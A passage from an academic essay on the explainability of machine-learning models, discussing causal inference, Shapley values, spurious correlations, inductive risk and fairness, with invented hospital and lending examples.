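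In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that the claim that opaque systems are scientifically explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone knows what that was. If it means that people can always give a true description of what produced the output, he thinks it is false. He gives three main reasons:

- The layers of a network transform its inputs in such complex and interdependent ways that nobody can make sense of the connection between the inputs and the learned weights.
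- Nobody has direct access to the hidden layers, and many different settings of the weights would perform equally well, so nobody can verify which ones produced the output.
- Scientific laws are general, whereas a list of weights is a collection of particular facts about one network.

The clock network is a counterexample to the first reason. Its hidden units also transform their inputs nonlinearly, yet Nanda and colleagues could trace how the network converts the input numbers into cosines and sines and then into the answer.

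In the second reason, Páez confuses what the training data can show about a network's weights with what anyone can find out about them. Many settings of the weights may fit the same data, so the data alone can't show which setting a network has, but anyone with a copy of the network can read the weights directly. Páez's point applies to people who can use a commercial model only through a website, but not to researchers who have the weights. Those researchers may still find several simplified descriptions that fit the network.

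The third reason is a good objection to a bare list of weights, which also wouldn't help most people understand the output, even if the output follows from it. But the clock explanation describes one procedure that covers all 12,769 pairs of numbers, and it rests on trigonometric identities that hold for every angle. It may not be a law of nature, but it is general enough to explain sums that the researchers never examined individually.

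Páez could still object that the explanation isn't strictly true. The five cosine scores account for 95% of the variation in the outputs, and the network works better when researchers remove what the explanation leaves out, so the explanation describes a simpler network than the real one. Páez thinks a simplified model can provide understanding if it is "true enough", but he doesn't count this as scientific explanation in the traditional sense. Wu and colleagues suggest a way to address this objection. They calculate how far a real network can depart from the idealised one, which turns an approximate explanation into a true statement about the real network's accuracy.

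He also rejects causal explanations of networks, arguing that a network is a mathematical structure and only the computer running it has causes and effects. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman agrees that networks are mathematical objects but thinks people can still explain them by how their outputs depend on their inputs and weights. On this view, an ablation would show what an output depends on rather than what causes it, but researchers could still run the same experiment and would get the same result.

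The clock case undermines Páez's reasons because it shows that people can give an informative and very nearly true explanation of a neural network. It doesn't show that they always can, as his opponents claim and Páez denies. Wu and colleagues could explain only about half of their networks, even for shuffling five cards.

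## From a pattern in the model to a cause in the world

Unlike modular addition, the asthma rule has a cause outside the model. Someone could trace every step by which the pneumonia model lowers an asthmatic's predicted risk and still not know why fewer asthmatics died.

Inspecting the model further wouldn't help. Suppose two hospitals have identical records, but different causes produced them. Running the same training procedure on both sets, with the same random numbers, gives identical models, so nobody could tell from the model which causes produced the records. The problem is common because different causes often produce the same data.

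### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes, as when a researcher assigns a treatment by tossing a coin. On the graph, this deletes the arrows that point into the variable and leaves the other arrows unchanged.

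Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a variable from intervening on it. E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among cases where X happens to be x, while E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average Y would have if someone set X to x in every case.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give the example of a student whose grade depends on hours of study. A teacher who knows only the grades may be able to estimate the hours well with a fitted formula. But giving a student a few extra points doesn't change how long that student studied.

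A confounder is a variable that influences both X and Y, so X and Y can be associated even if neither influences the other. Age, for example, turns hair grey and raises the risk of death. A mediator lies on a path from X to Y and passes on some or all of X's influence. For example, smoking damages the lungs, and that damage shortens life.

A common cause and a causal chain can look the same in data. If age causes both grey hair and death, and explains the whole association between them, the association disappears among people of the same age. It would also disappear if grey hair made people older and age then killed them. Causal graphs that imply the same pattern of independence are called Markov equivalent, and tests of independence can't distinguish them. We reject the chain because we know that dyeing someone's hair doesn't change their age.

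### The asthma pattern with invented figures

The following invented figures show what the pneumonia records might have revealed if they had included intensive care.

| | Share given intensive care | Deaths with it | Deaths without it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthmatics | 90% | 8% | 30% | 10.2% |
| Other patients | 20% | 5% | 15% | 13% |

The overall rates are averages, weighted by how many patients received each kind of care:

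asthmatics: 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 30% = 10.2%
other patients: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%

Asthma looks protective overall, although asthmatics die more often than other patients at each level of care.

Care is a mediator here. Asthma leads doctors to give intensive care, which lowers the risk of death, but asthma also raises the risk directly. If we assume for simplicity that the graph has no confounders, the overall difference of −2.8 percentage points is the total causal effect of asthma in a hospital that treats asthmatics this way. The differences at a fixed level of care, 3 points with intensive care and 15 without, are also causal effects of asthma. Which effect matters depends on the decision someone has to make.

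If only 20% of asthmatics received intensive care, the same share as among other patients, 25.6% of them would die (0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 30%). The pattern therefore has a world explanation, in which asthma directly adds 12.6 percentage points to the death rate and the extra care subtracts 15.4, leaving a net difference of −2.8 points.

An analyst who treated intensive care as a confounder would adjust for it by calculating the death rates the two groups would have if both received the average mix of care. If one patient in ten has asthma, then 27% of all patients receive intensive care, and the adjusted death rates are 24.1% for asthmatics and 12.3% for the others. The difference of 11.8 points is the effect asthma would have if the hospital gave intensive care to 27% of each group, not its total effect under the hospital's actual policy.

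The same numbers could describe a different case, in which the "asthmatics" are patients who took a new drug and "intensive care" is having a mild illness. The illness was mild or severe before doctors prescribed the drug, and they mostly gave it to mild cases, so severity is now a confounder. If it is the only one, the drug raises deaths by 11.8 points, and the apparent benefit of 2.8 points arises only because healthier patients took it.

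The two hospitals have identical records, so a model trained on either table would have the same weights, and a complete account of its calculations would be equally true of both. Telling the mediator from the confounder requires knowing what the columns stand for and which variable came first.

### When a curve from the model shows an effect

Analysts often summarise a complicated model with a partial dependence plot, which shows how its average prediction changes with one input. For an input X and the remaining inputs C, the plot shows

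PD(x) = E[g(x, C)] = ∫ g(x, c) dP(c)

where g is the model's prediction and P is the distribution of the other inputs. To estimate the value for asthma, the analyst changes the asthma entry to "yes" for every patient in the data, leaves the other entries alone, and averages the predictions. The analyst then does the same with "no".

Zhao and Hastie point out that this has the same form as a formula Pearl derived for estimating causal effects from observations, called back-door adjustment:

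E[Y | do(X = x)] = ∫ E[Y | X = x, C = c] dP(c)

If the model accurately predicts the average outcome for each combination of inputs, the two formulas give the same answer. Pearl's formula gives a causal effect if C meets two conditions:

1. C contains nothing that X influences, directly or indirectly.
2. C blocks every back-door path, meaning every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Roughly, C must account for all the common causes of X and Y.

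The plot alone doesn't show whether the inputs meet these conditions. Zhao and Hastie therefore require a causal diagram based on domain knowledge, as well as a model that predicts well and a suitable way of plotting it.

In the invented figures, a model with asthma as its only input has a partial dependence of 10.2% for asthmatics and 13% for others. This correctly gives the total effect, and asthma looks protective. Adding intensive care as an input makes the model more accurate but changes the two values to 24.1% and 12.3%, so asthma looks dangerous. Each plot describes its own model correctly. The values differ because the second calculation holds care fixed, and since asthma influences care, the first condition fails.

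Zhao and Hastie also tried the method on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They trained three kinds of model, and the plots suggested that air pollution hardly affected prices until it reached a certain level, where prices dropped. To read this as an effect of pollution, they had to assume that pollution did not influence any of the other inputs, such as crime and the age of the houses, and that these inputs blocked every back-door path. They describe these assumptions as their subjective judgement and leave open whether the drop is causal.

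*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) describes a related method for inputs that influence each other. The analyst sets one input to a new value, works out how the others would change as a result, and plots the model's predictions for the changed cases. In the example, giving a patient asthma would also change the patient's chance of intensive care. But the analyst has to supply a structural causal model of the inputs, because the trained model doesn't contain one.

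### Three ways to divide the credit

Shapley values explain a single prediction by dividing credit among its inputs. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a model with n inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The sum covers every set T of inputs that does not contain i, where |T| is the number of inputs in T and v(T) is the expected prediction when only those inputs are known. The credit for i is the average change in the expected prediction when i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time. The credits for all the inputs add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

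The difficulty is what to assume about the inputs outside T. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates this with a model that has two inputs and ignores one of them. As a concrete version, suppose that half the patients have asthma, and that all of them and no one else have an inhaler prescription. The model gives a score of 1 to anyone with a prescription and 0 to anyone else, and never uses the asthma entry. The average score is ½, so a patient with both scores ½ above average, and that ½ must be divided between the two inputs.

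Conditional Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. If we first learn that the patient has asthma, we can infer that there is a prescription, so the expected score rises from ½ to 1. Learning about asthma after the prescription doesn't change the expected score. Asthma therefore gets (½ + 0)/2 = ¼, although the model doesn't use it, and the prescription gets the other ¼.

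Interventional (or marginal) Shapley values draw the unknown inputs from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. Knowing about asthma then leaves the expected score at ½, so asthma gets 0 and the prescription gets all the credit.

Janzing and colleagues prefer the interventional version because it never attributes any of the output to an input that the model doesn't use. They defend it as a causal measure, but only in the sense that a program's inputs cause its output. Their calculation requires no assumptions about how asthma, prescriptions and deaths influence each other in the world, and gives no information about those influences.

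Each version has a drawback. The conditional version needs a further model of how the inputs are related, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains. The interventional version runs the model on cases unlike its training data, such as asthmatics without a prescription. Researchers also disagree about whether an input should get credit for indirect influence. Someone checking whether the model disadvantages asthmatics might want asthma to get some credit, even though it affects the score only through prescriptions.

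*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, which sets the known inputs by intervention and lets their effects spread to the other inputs. Asthma gets a score of ¼ if it leads doctors to prescribe inhalers, and 0 if the causation runs the other way. The model and the data are the same in both cases, so the user has to choose the direction of causation before calculating the score.

### Reading importance scores as facts about the world

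Researchers in psychology, genetics and epidemiology have used importance scores to look for variables that matter in the world. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, tested this approach on simulated data where the right answer was known. One dataset had 10,000 cases, eight predictors and an outcome, Y. One predictor, X, strongly influenced Y, but only through a mediator, D. The correlation between X and Y was 0.92.

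Vowels trained a linear regression, a neural network and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. With all eight predictors included, every method rated X as unimportant. The regression coefficients and the neural network's Shapley values gave more importance to three other variables, including D. Both kinds of score for the random forest gave nearly all the importance to H, an effect of Y.

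A researcher who trusted the random forest would have dismissed a real cause and focused on a consequence. When Vowels removed H and D from the inputs, X came out as important in the regression and the neural network, but even someone who knew the true graph would still have found the random forest's scores hard to predict.

The low scores for X may describe the models accurately. Y had only two direct causes, D and one other predictor. Once a model has both, X adds no information about Y, so the model may make little use of it. Vowels accepts that importance scores can show which variables a model uses but objects to treating them as evidence about the world. The simulation shows that a strong predictor can get a low score even with plenty of data, but it used a single complex graph with linear relationships, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

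An accurate explanation of a model can also give people unjustified beliefs about causes in the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022) studied counterfactual explanations, which state how a prediction would have differed if an input had been different. In two experiments with 364 participants in total, people who saw such explanations of a system's predictions became more likely to think that the factors it used were causes in the real world. Telling them that such systems capture correlations, and not necessarily causal relationships, weakened this effect.

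### Link uncertainty

Scientists sometimes learn about the world from opaque models. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main limit on such learning is link uncertainty (a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon) rather than opacity.

Sullivan starts with a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin, representing people of different races, sit on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After several rounds the board is segregated. The model shows how mild individual preferences could produce segregation. Showing that such preferences actually do so required research into why people in real cities move, not knowledge of how the model was programmed.

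Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies melanoma from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low and the network can help them understand which moles need attention.
- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts many diseases from medical records. It did poorly on diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors screen for it at routine check-ups, which suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan considers it useful for suggesting hypotheses, but the reasons behind its predictions remain uncertain.
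- A third predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Shown two people, one gay and one straight, it could pick out the gay person 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for such photographs, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones.

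Sullivan argues that opacity can't explain why we learn more from one network than from another, because it is about the same in all three cases.

Räz and Beisbart object that the comparison supports only half of the conclusion. It suggests that the link to the world matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't, because the three networks are equally opaque. They also reject the analogy with Schelling's model. Schelling chose simple rules and could reason about them, whereas a network learns its rules in training, and even its developers can't state them.

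Räz and Beisbart mainly argue that scientists need to know why a network succeeds. A network that predicts well because of spurious correlations doesn't explain the phenomenon. The pneumonia model is one of their examples. Sullivan could reply that spurious correlations are a problem with the link between the model and the phenomenon. Räz and Beisbart answer that finding out which features a network uses, and how it combines them, is a matter of understanding the network. They conclude that knowledge of the network and knowledge of the link can't be neatly separated, though they grant that an opaque network can suggest ideas worth investigating.

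The asthma case supports Räz and Beisbart on this point. The doctors could suggest a cause only because someone could read the rule to them. If the same pattern had been hidden in the weights of an equally accurate network, they would have had nothing to explain. Räz and Beisbart are less convincing when they suggest that mathematical guarantees of accuracy on new data would make spurious correlations unlikely. Such a guarantee usually assumes that the new cases resemble the old ones. The asthma rule would satisfy it, because the rule predicts correctly as long as the hospital keeps giving asthmatics the same care.

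Both sides in this dispute agree that inspecting the model cannot by itself explain the phenomenon. Räz and Beisbart think scientists need more insight into the model, but they don't claim that this insight could replace evidence about the world.

### Whether the causal knowledge can come afterwards

Inspecting a model doesn't provide all the knowledge needed to explain a pattern, but researchers can acquire the rest after the model is built. Sullivan suggests that they can reduce link uncertainty with clinical trials, long-term studies or further statistical models, all of which can follow the discovery of a pattern.

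Experiments are the clearest case. Nobody can assign asthma at random, but if doctors were unsure whether intensive care helps a certain group of patients, they could assign it by lot. Random assignment removes the arrows into care in the causal diagram, so doctors' choices about whom to treat can't explain a difference in deaths. The researchers wouldn't need a prior belief about whether care works. But they would have to think of testing it, and assume that patients mostly received the care assigned to them, that treating one patient didn't affect another, and that patients outside the trial would respond similarly.

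Causal discovery goes further, since it tries to find parts of the causal graph without any experiment. One standard method, the PC algorithm, works as follows:

1. It starts with a graph in which a line connects every pair of variables.
2. For each pair, it tests whether the two are independent, either overall or among cases that agree on some of the other variables. If so, it deletes the line between them.
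3. It adds arrowheads wherever the pattern of independence allows only one direction, and leaves the other lines without arrowheads.

A burglar alarm illustrates the third step. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes occur independently, and either can set off the alarm. Among nights when the alarm sounded, they are no longer independent, because an earthquake would explain the alarm and make a burglary less likely. The alarm is a collider, a variable that two others influence. A collider leaves a different pattern from a confounder or a mediator, so the algorithm can infer that both arrows point to the alarm without any information about what an alarm is.

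With suitable assumptions, we can sometimes use observational data to answer questions about interventions. This is a good reply to Facchini and Termine's claim that such data can answer only questions about what occurs together. The assumptions are about causes, but they are general and don't require knowledge of alarms or medicine.

One assumption is that the graph includes every common cause of the variables in it. Another is faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the graph's structure implies it, not because influences happen to cancel out. The stairwell lamp violates faithfulness. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, the lamp is on half the time whether the first switch is up or down. Each switch on its own is therefore independent of the lamp, so the PC algorithm would delete both lines, leaving a graph in which neither switch affects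 the lamp.

Even when the assumptions hold, the algorithm may learn very little. In the invented asthma figures, asthma, care and death are all associated with each other, and each pair stays associated when the third variable is held fixed. The algorithm therefore deletes no lines and adds no arrowheads. Six graphs fit the figures equally well, one for each possible causal order of the three variables, including those in which death comes first. Anyone who knows that asthma precedes admission and admission precedes death can choose the right graph, but that knowledge, though elementary, is causal.

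The algorithm did better on the complex dataset that Vowels simulated. It recovered most of the graph, but did not determine the direction of some links and connected one variable to the wrong cause. The result depends on how strict the user makes the tests of independence.

Hidden variables are a further problem. Some algorithms, such as FCI, allow for unmeasured common causes and mark where one may be present. A hidden mediator is harder to detect, because an arrow from asthma to death is correct whatever the steps between them. Even perfect causal discovery on the pneumonia records could not have identified intensive care as the reason for the pattern.

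Pearl's front-door adjustment can sometimes estimate an effect despite a hidden confounder. As *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* explains, it works if a measured mediator carries the whole effect and shares no unmeasured confounders with the cause or the outcome. Researchers rarely use it, and they need outside knowledge to judge whether a mediator meets these conditions.

A trial or a discovery algorithm can reveal a cause that nobody knew, so these methods refute the strong thesis if "prior" means that people must know the cause before the machine finds the pattern. They are consistent with the weaker claim that the knowledge has to come from outside the model, because each one needs evidence about the world, assumptions, or both.

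### Causal discovery applied to a model's predictions

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, use causal discovery to find which properties of an image influence a model's prediction. The user needs the model's predictions and a list of properties for each image, such as the shape of a bird's wing or the presence of fluid around a lung, but not access to the model's internals. Such properties can distinguish a wing's shape from its pattern, which a heat map can't do.

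The method runs FCI on the properties and the predictions together. The only background knowledge it needs is that a prediction can't change what is in the image. An arrow from a property to the prediction means the property influences the prediction. A double-headed arrow means the two are associated only because of some unmeasured common cause. FCI sometimes can't determine which of these is the case.

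Sani and colleagues first tried this on simulated pictures of bars, circles and triangles. They built a classifier that used only vertical and horizontal bars. Triangles were more common in pictures with horizontal bars, so they were associated with the classifier's output without influencing it. They then left horizontal bars off the list, to imitate a user who hadn't thought of them. FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause and put a double-headed arrow between triangles and the output. This arrow indicated that triangles didn't influence the output and that something important was missing from the list, but it didn't identify what was missing.

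An incomplete list of properties can cause serious errors in other methods. Sani and colleagues construct a case in which leaving out one relevant property gives a second property a Shapley value of zero, even though the second property influences the prediction.

Sani and colleagues also studied a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 240 images, half from patients with pneumonia, and seven findings taken from radiologists' reports. Three of the findings, including fluid around the lung and partial collapse of the lung, repeatedly appeared as possible causes of the network's prediction. The researchers call this reassuring because these conditions are clinically relevant to pneumonia. But nobody knew which findings the network used, so the researchers judged the result by existing medical knowledge, which would not have been available for an unfamiliar pattern.

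The method explains the network's prediction rather than the disease. An arrow from fluid to the prediction means that changing the fluid in the image would change the network's output. The arrow would be the same whether fluid caused pneumonia or resulted from it. The method assumes faithfulness and that no listed property completely determines another. If it can't rule out hidden common causes, it may return only weak conclusions. Sani and colleagues note that stronger conclusions require stronger background assumptions.

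The user's main contribution is the list of properties. Sani and colleagues looked for ways to extract such a list automatically, but none suited their purpose. Some methods relied on categories that people had already labelled, and others produced features that people might not recognise. The researchers say features learned with less human guidance tend to be harder to interpret, and they think human judgement may be necessary at this step.

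## Where knowledge of values enters

Someone who knew every weight in a model and every cause behind the pattern it had learned would still have choices to make. Four of them may depend on what matters to people: which contrast to explain, which of many causes to pick out, whether to call a correlation spurious, and how much evidence to require. An invented example from lending helps test whether each one does.

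### A lending example

Suppose that in some city 15% of low-income borrowers default on their loans, compared with 3% of high-income borrowers. In district A, 75% of borrowers have low incomes. In district B, 25% do. The default rates are therefore

district A: 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 3% = 12%
district B: 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 3% = 6%

A model given only addresses will learn that borrowers in district A are twice as likely to default as those in district B. But borrowers with the same income default equally often in both districts. The district predicts default only because incomes differ between the two, so a lender who knows an applicant's income learns nothing more about the risk of default from the address.

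Suppose also that everyone agrees on the causal graph. District A has few well-paid jobs nearby, so living there lowers people's incomes, and low income makes default more likely.

### Choosing a contrast

A request for an explanation usually contains an unstated "rather than". If someone asks why district A's default rate is 12% rather than district B's 6%, the answer is its mix of incomes. If someone asks why low-income borrowers default at a rate of 15% rather than 3%, the mix of incomes is irrelevant, and the answer may be that they have no savings to use when they lose a job. If a well-paid applicant from district A asks why the model refused her but accepted a colleague from district B on the same salary, the answer is her address.

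All of these answers are true, and neither the figures nor the graph determines which one to give. A computer could list the contrasts, but the list would be too long to be useful. The readable pneumonia model had 46 items per patient. Even if each item could only be "yes" or "no", there would be about 70 trillion possible records to compare with any one patient's.

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, argue that people narrow the possibilities they consider by looking for something abnormal and imagining a more normal alternative. They describe a reviewer who rejects a philosophy paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times per page. Whoever wrote the paper will naturally think about what an ordinary reviewer would have done, rather than what would have happened if the reviewer had written a pop song about the paper.

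In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read about a man who died in a traffic accident on his way home, then completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those told that he had left work early tended to wish he had left at his regular time, and those told that he had taken an unusual route tended to wish he had taken his usual one.

This kind of normality doesn't always involve values, because records of the man's journeys would show his usual route. But choosing a contrast requires some idea of what the person asking wants to know. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, points out that two people can ask "why this decision?" and need different information. Someone from a group that often suffers discrimination may be asking whether bias played a part. Once it is clear what the person wants to know, the model and the facts determine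 the answer.

### Selecting one cause among many

Most outcomes have many causes. A borrower might not have defaulted with a higher income, more savings or a lower interest rate, yet people often single out one of these as *the* cause. Hitchcock and Knobe distinguish such judgements from knowledge of causal structure, which covers everything the outcome depends on. Knowing the structure is enough to predict what any intervention would do, but not to decide which interventions are worth considering. A student might not have failed a test if a lion had eaten the teacher, but it is more useful for her to consider drinking less the night before.

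They argue that people tend to select causes that violate a norm. In one experiment, people read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist later has no pen to write down a message. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), people gave an average rating of 5.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem. A separate group gave the same statement about the assistant an average of 2.8.

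To test whether the participants were simply blaming the professor, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people two stories in which there was nobody to blame. Of these people, 327 had a doctorate or professorship in philosophy. In one story, a patient can receive a drug only if both a pharmacist and a doctor approve it. Hospital policy forbids using the drug for this condition, but the doctor approves it anyway and the patient recovers. People agreed more strongly that the doctor's decision caused the recovery (3.9) than that the pharmacist's did (2.5).

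In the other story, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is designed to touch the battery, and the red wire is supposed to stay elsewhere. People rated the red wire 4.9 and the black wire 2.7. The philosophers' ratings followed the same pattern in both stories.

Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because it directs attention to good places to intervene. Moving the black wire would also prevent the short circuit, but it might disturb something else in the machine. Someone who inspected the machine without knowing its design could discover that the short circuit needs both wires, but not that the red one is out of place.

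In the lending example too, two people can agree on the entire causal graph and still select different causes. A politician who thinks employers in district A pay unfairly low wages may call those wages the cause of the defaults. A bank manager who takes wages as given may blame the bank for making loans that people can't afford.

However, only some of the norms in these experiments are values. Hitchcock and Knobe include statistical norms, which describe what usually happens, as well as moral norms and norms about how a thing should function. They think people combine these into a single sense of what is normal. An investigator could learn some of these norms from data, but couldn't tell from data alone whether district A's wages are unfair.

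### Calling a correlation spurious

Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious if neither variable causes the other. For instance, the tides and the brightness of the night sky are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide wouldn't make the night brighter, but someone could still use the brightness to predict the tide.

Machine-learning researchers seldom use this definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and classified the reasons given for treating a correlation as spurious. Some papers included more than one.

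| Reason for calling a pattern spurious | Papers |
|---|---|
| It doesn't hold for new data | 126 (44%) |
| It isn't relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Using it is harmful | 80 (28%) |
| A person wouldn't use it for the task | 53 (18%) |
| It isn't causal | 12 (4%) |

Sometimes several reasons for rejecting a correlation apply at once. Bell and Wang discuss a network for detecting pneumonia that relied on a metal token technicians place on patients during an X-ray. Hospitals position the token slightly differently, so the network could use its position to infer something about where the X-ray came from and therefore how common pneumonia was there. The token has nothing to do with the disease, and relying on it would cause errors at other hospitals. No doctor would use it for a diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis could harm a patient.

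In other cases the reasons conflict. An image generator asked for pictures of nurses may produce mostly women. Most nurses are women, but people may still object that the images reinforce a stereotype. The asthma pattern in the invented hospital figures is causal and holds for new patients as long as the hospital keeps its policy, but using it to decide whom to send home would be dangerous.

The district pattern also shows how much depends on the definition. The pattern is causal, because living in district A lowers people's incomes. But it would stop predicting defaults if a new employer there raised wages, and it may be harmful even while it still predicts them.

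Bell and Wang point out that no pattern holds under every possible condition, so whether a pattern holds for new data is not a purely factual question. Someone has to decide which conditions matter, and researchers rarely specify them. For example, a lender that plans to use a model for six months may not need to consider the effects of a factory that will open in five years. Once the lender has chosen the conditions, testing the pattern is an ordinary empirical matter.

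Researchers also disagree about which methods deal best with spurious correlations. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one standard test could do badly on another. Different ideas of what is spurious might explain some of these differences in results, but Bell and colleagues also concluded that some of the tests don't measure performance meaningfully.

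### Deciding how much evidence is enough

An investigator can never be completely certain that an explanation is right. The risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one is called inductive risk, and many philosophers think investigators should consider the consequences of such errors when deciding whether to accept a hypothesis.

A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that an explanation is true, F the cost of accepting it if it is false, and M the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pM. Accepting is therefore better if

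p > F / (F + M)

If wrongly accepting the explanation is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the explanation only has to be more likely than not. If wrongly accepting it is 19 times as bad, its probability, p, must be above 95%. A bank's analyst who is 90% sure that the district matters only through income should accept this explanation in the first case but not in the second.

Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, applies this reasoning to the melanoma and sexual-orientation networks discussed earlier. The idea that faces reveal sexual orientation resembles theories used to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan argues that accepting it therefore requires more evidence about the world and greater confidence that researchers have correctly identified what the network uses.

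The analyst could report the 90% figure and let other people decide what to do, which would keep the probability separate from the costs. But researchers usually make other choices before they can calculate a probability, and some of these involve values too. Sullivan discusses a study of racial bias in American police stops in which the records contained each officer's impression of the driver's race. The researchers suggested asking drivers their race or having someone else judge it from their licence photographs. These methods could give different answers about bias, and choosing between them requires a view about what race is and who should define it.

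In the 2022 work, Sullivan goes further and argues that the stakes can affect whether someone understands a decision at all. Zoe and Thijs both see housing recommendations based on "users like you", but Zoe urgently needs an apartment and knows that housing websites can be biased, while Thijs is in no hurry and has no such worry. Sullivan thinks Zoe needs to know more than Thijs about what this phrase means to understand her recommendations. But it may be simpler to say that Zoe is asking an additional question, whether the website uses her nationality or race. Higher stakes give her a good reason to ask it and to want stronger evidence for the answer, but they don't change why the website made the recommendation.

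### A legitimate reason or a proxy

The lending example becomes harder if the law forbids lenders to consider whether an applicant belongs to a certain ethnic group. Suppose 1,000 applicants belong to the group and 1,000 do not. Landlords in district B used to refuse to rent to members of the group, so 800 of the applicants in the group live in district A and only 200 in district B. Of the other applicants, 200 live in district A and 800 in district B. Group membership affects income only through where people live.

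The lender can accept half of the applicants and considers two rules.

| Rule | Group members refused | Others refused | Default rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse district A | 80% | 20% | 6% |
| Refuse low incomes | 65% | 35% | 3% |

The income rule is more accurate, and it reduces the difference between the groups without removing it. Neither rule uses group membership directly.

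*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) offers a way to describe the disagreement about such rules. It starts from a causal graph that includes the decision and the protected attribute, here membership of the ethnic group. The analyst can then mark other variables as resolving variables or proxies. The protected attribute influences a resolving variable, but in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A proxy is a variable that the analyst thinks should not influence the decision. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) gives an example of a proxy: whether someone plays the game *Candy Crush*, when a model uses this only to guess the person's sex.

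One analyst might mark income as a resolving variable, reasoning that a lender may reasonably ask whether people can afford to repay. The income rule is then acceptable because group membership influences its decisions only through income, while the district rule is unacceptable because group membership can influence its decisions in other ways.

Another analyst might mark the district as a proxy, because past discrimination determined who lives there. The decision should then have the same probability whichever district someone is made to live in:

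P(refuse | do(district = A)) = P(refuse | do(district = B))

These probabilities are 100% and 0% under the district rule. They are 75% and 25% under the income rule, because moving someone to district A makes a low income more likely. This analyst therefore rejects both rules, although the two analysts agree on every number and every arrow.

Kilbertus and colleagues show that criteria based only on observational data can't determine whether a protected attribute influences a decision in ways that no resolving variable accounts for. A causal graph makes it possible to tell, but only after someone has marked which variables are resolving. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus describes this marking as a deliberate judgement about fairness.

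Suppose instead that the group consists of art college graduates who moved to district A for its cheap studios. The figures and the graph could be the same, but far fewer people would object to the income rule. The difference is partly factual, since nobody forced the artists to live there. But the ethnic group's history matters to the decision only if one also thinks that lenders shouldn't add to the effects of past discrimination.

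Sullivan makes a similar point with two models that use a person's postal code. One is COMPAS, which American courts have used to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. The other is an imagined model that predicts cancer for people who live near an old toxic waste site. A doctor can reasonably tell a patient that people in her area have more cancer. But a judge who denies a man parole because people in his area commit more crimes hasn't given him an adequate reason, even if the statistics are true, since the man can reply that what matters is what he himself would do.

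### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

A model can do what its developers trained it to do and still treat people unfairly, as a case from American health care shows. Health systems used commercial algorithms to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used one that affected millions of patients.

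Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients to whom the algorithm had given the same risk score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, as shown by signs of uncontrolled illness, so the score did not measure need equally well for both groups. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

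They traced the problem to the algorithm predicting the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was. Sick people usually cost more to treat, so cost looked like a good substitute for need by some measures of accuracy. But because access to care was unequal, less money was spent on Black patients. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one receives $10,000 of care and the other, who has trouble getting appointments, receives $7,000. A perfect predictor of cost will rank the first person higher, although both need the same help.

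Inspecting the algorithm's weights could have shown how it predicted costs, but not that equally ill patients received unequal care. Discovering this required a separate measure of illness and a comparison between groups. Recognising it as a fault also required the view that help should go to the people who need it most, because someone who only wanted to forecast next year's bills would have had no reason to object.

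The value judgement here was hardly controversial, since the program was meant to help patients with complex needs. Value knowledge can be something everyone already shares, and in this case the hard part was noticing that the algorithm's target didn't match it.

### Describing a rule and justifying it

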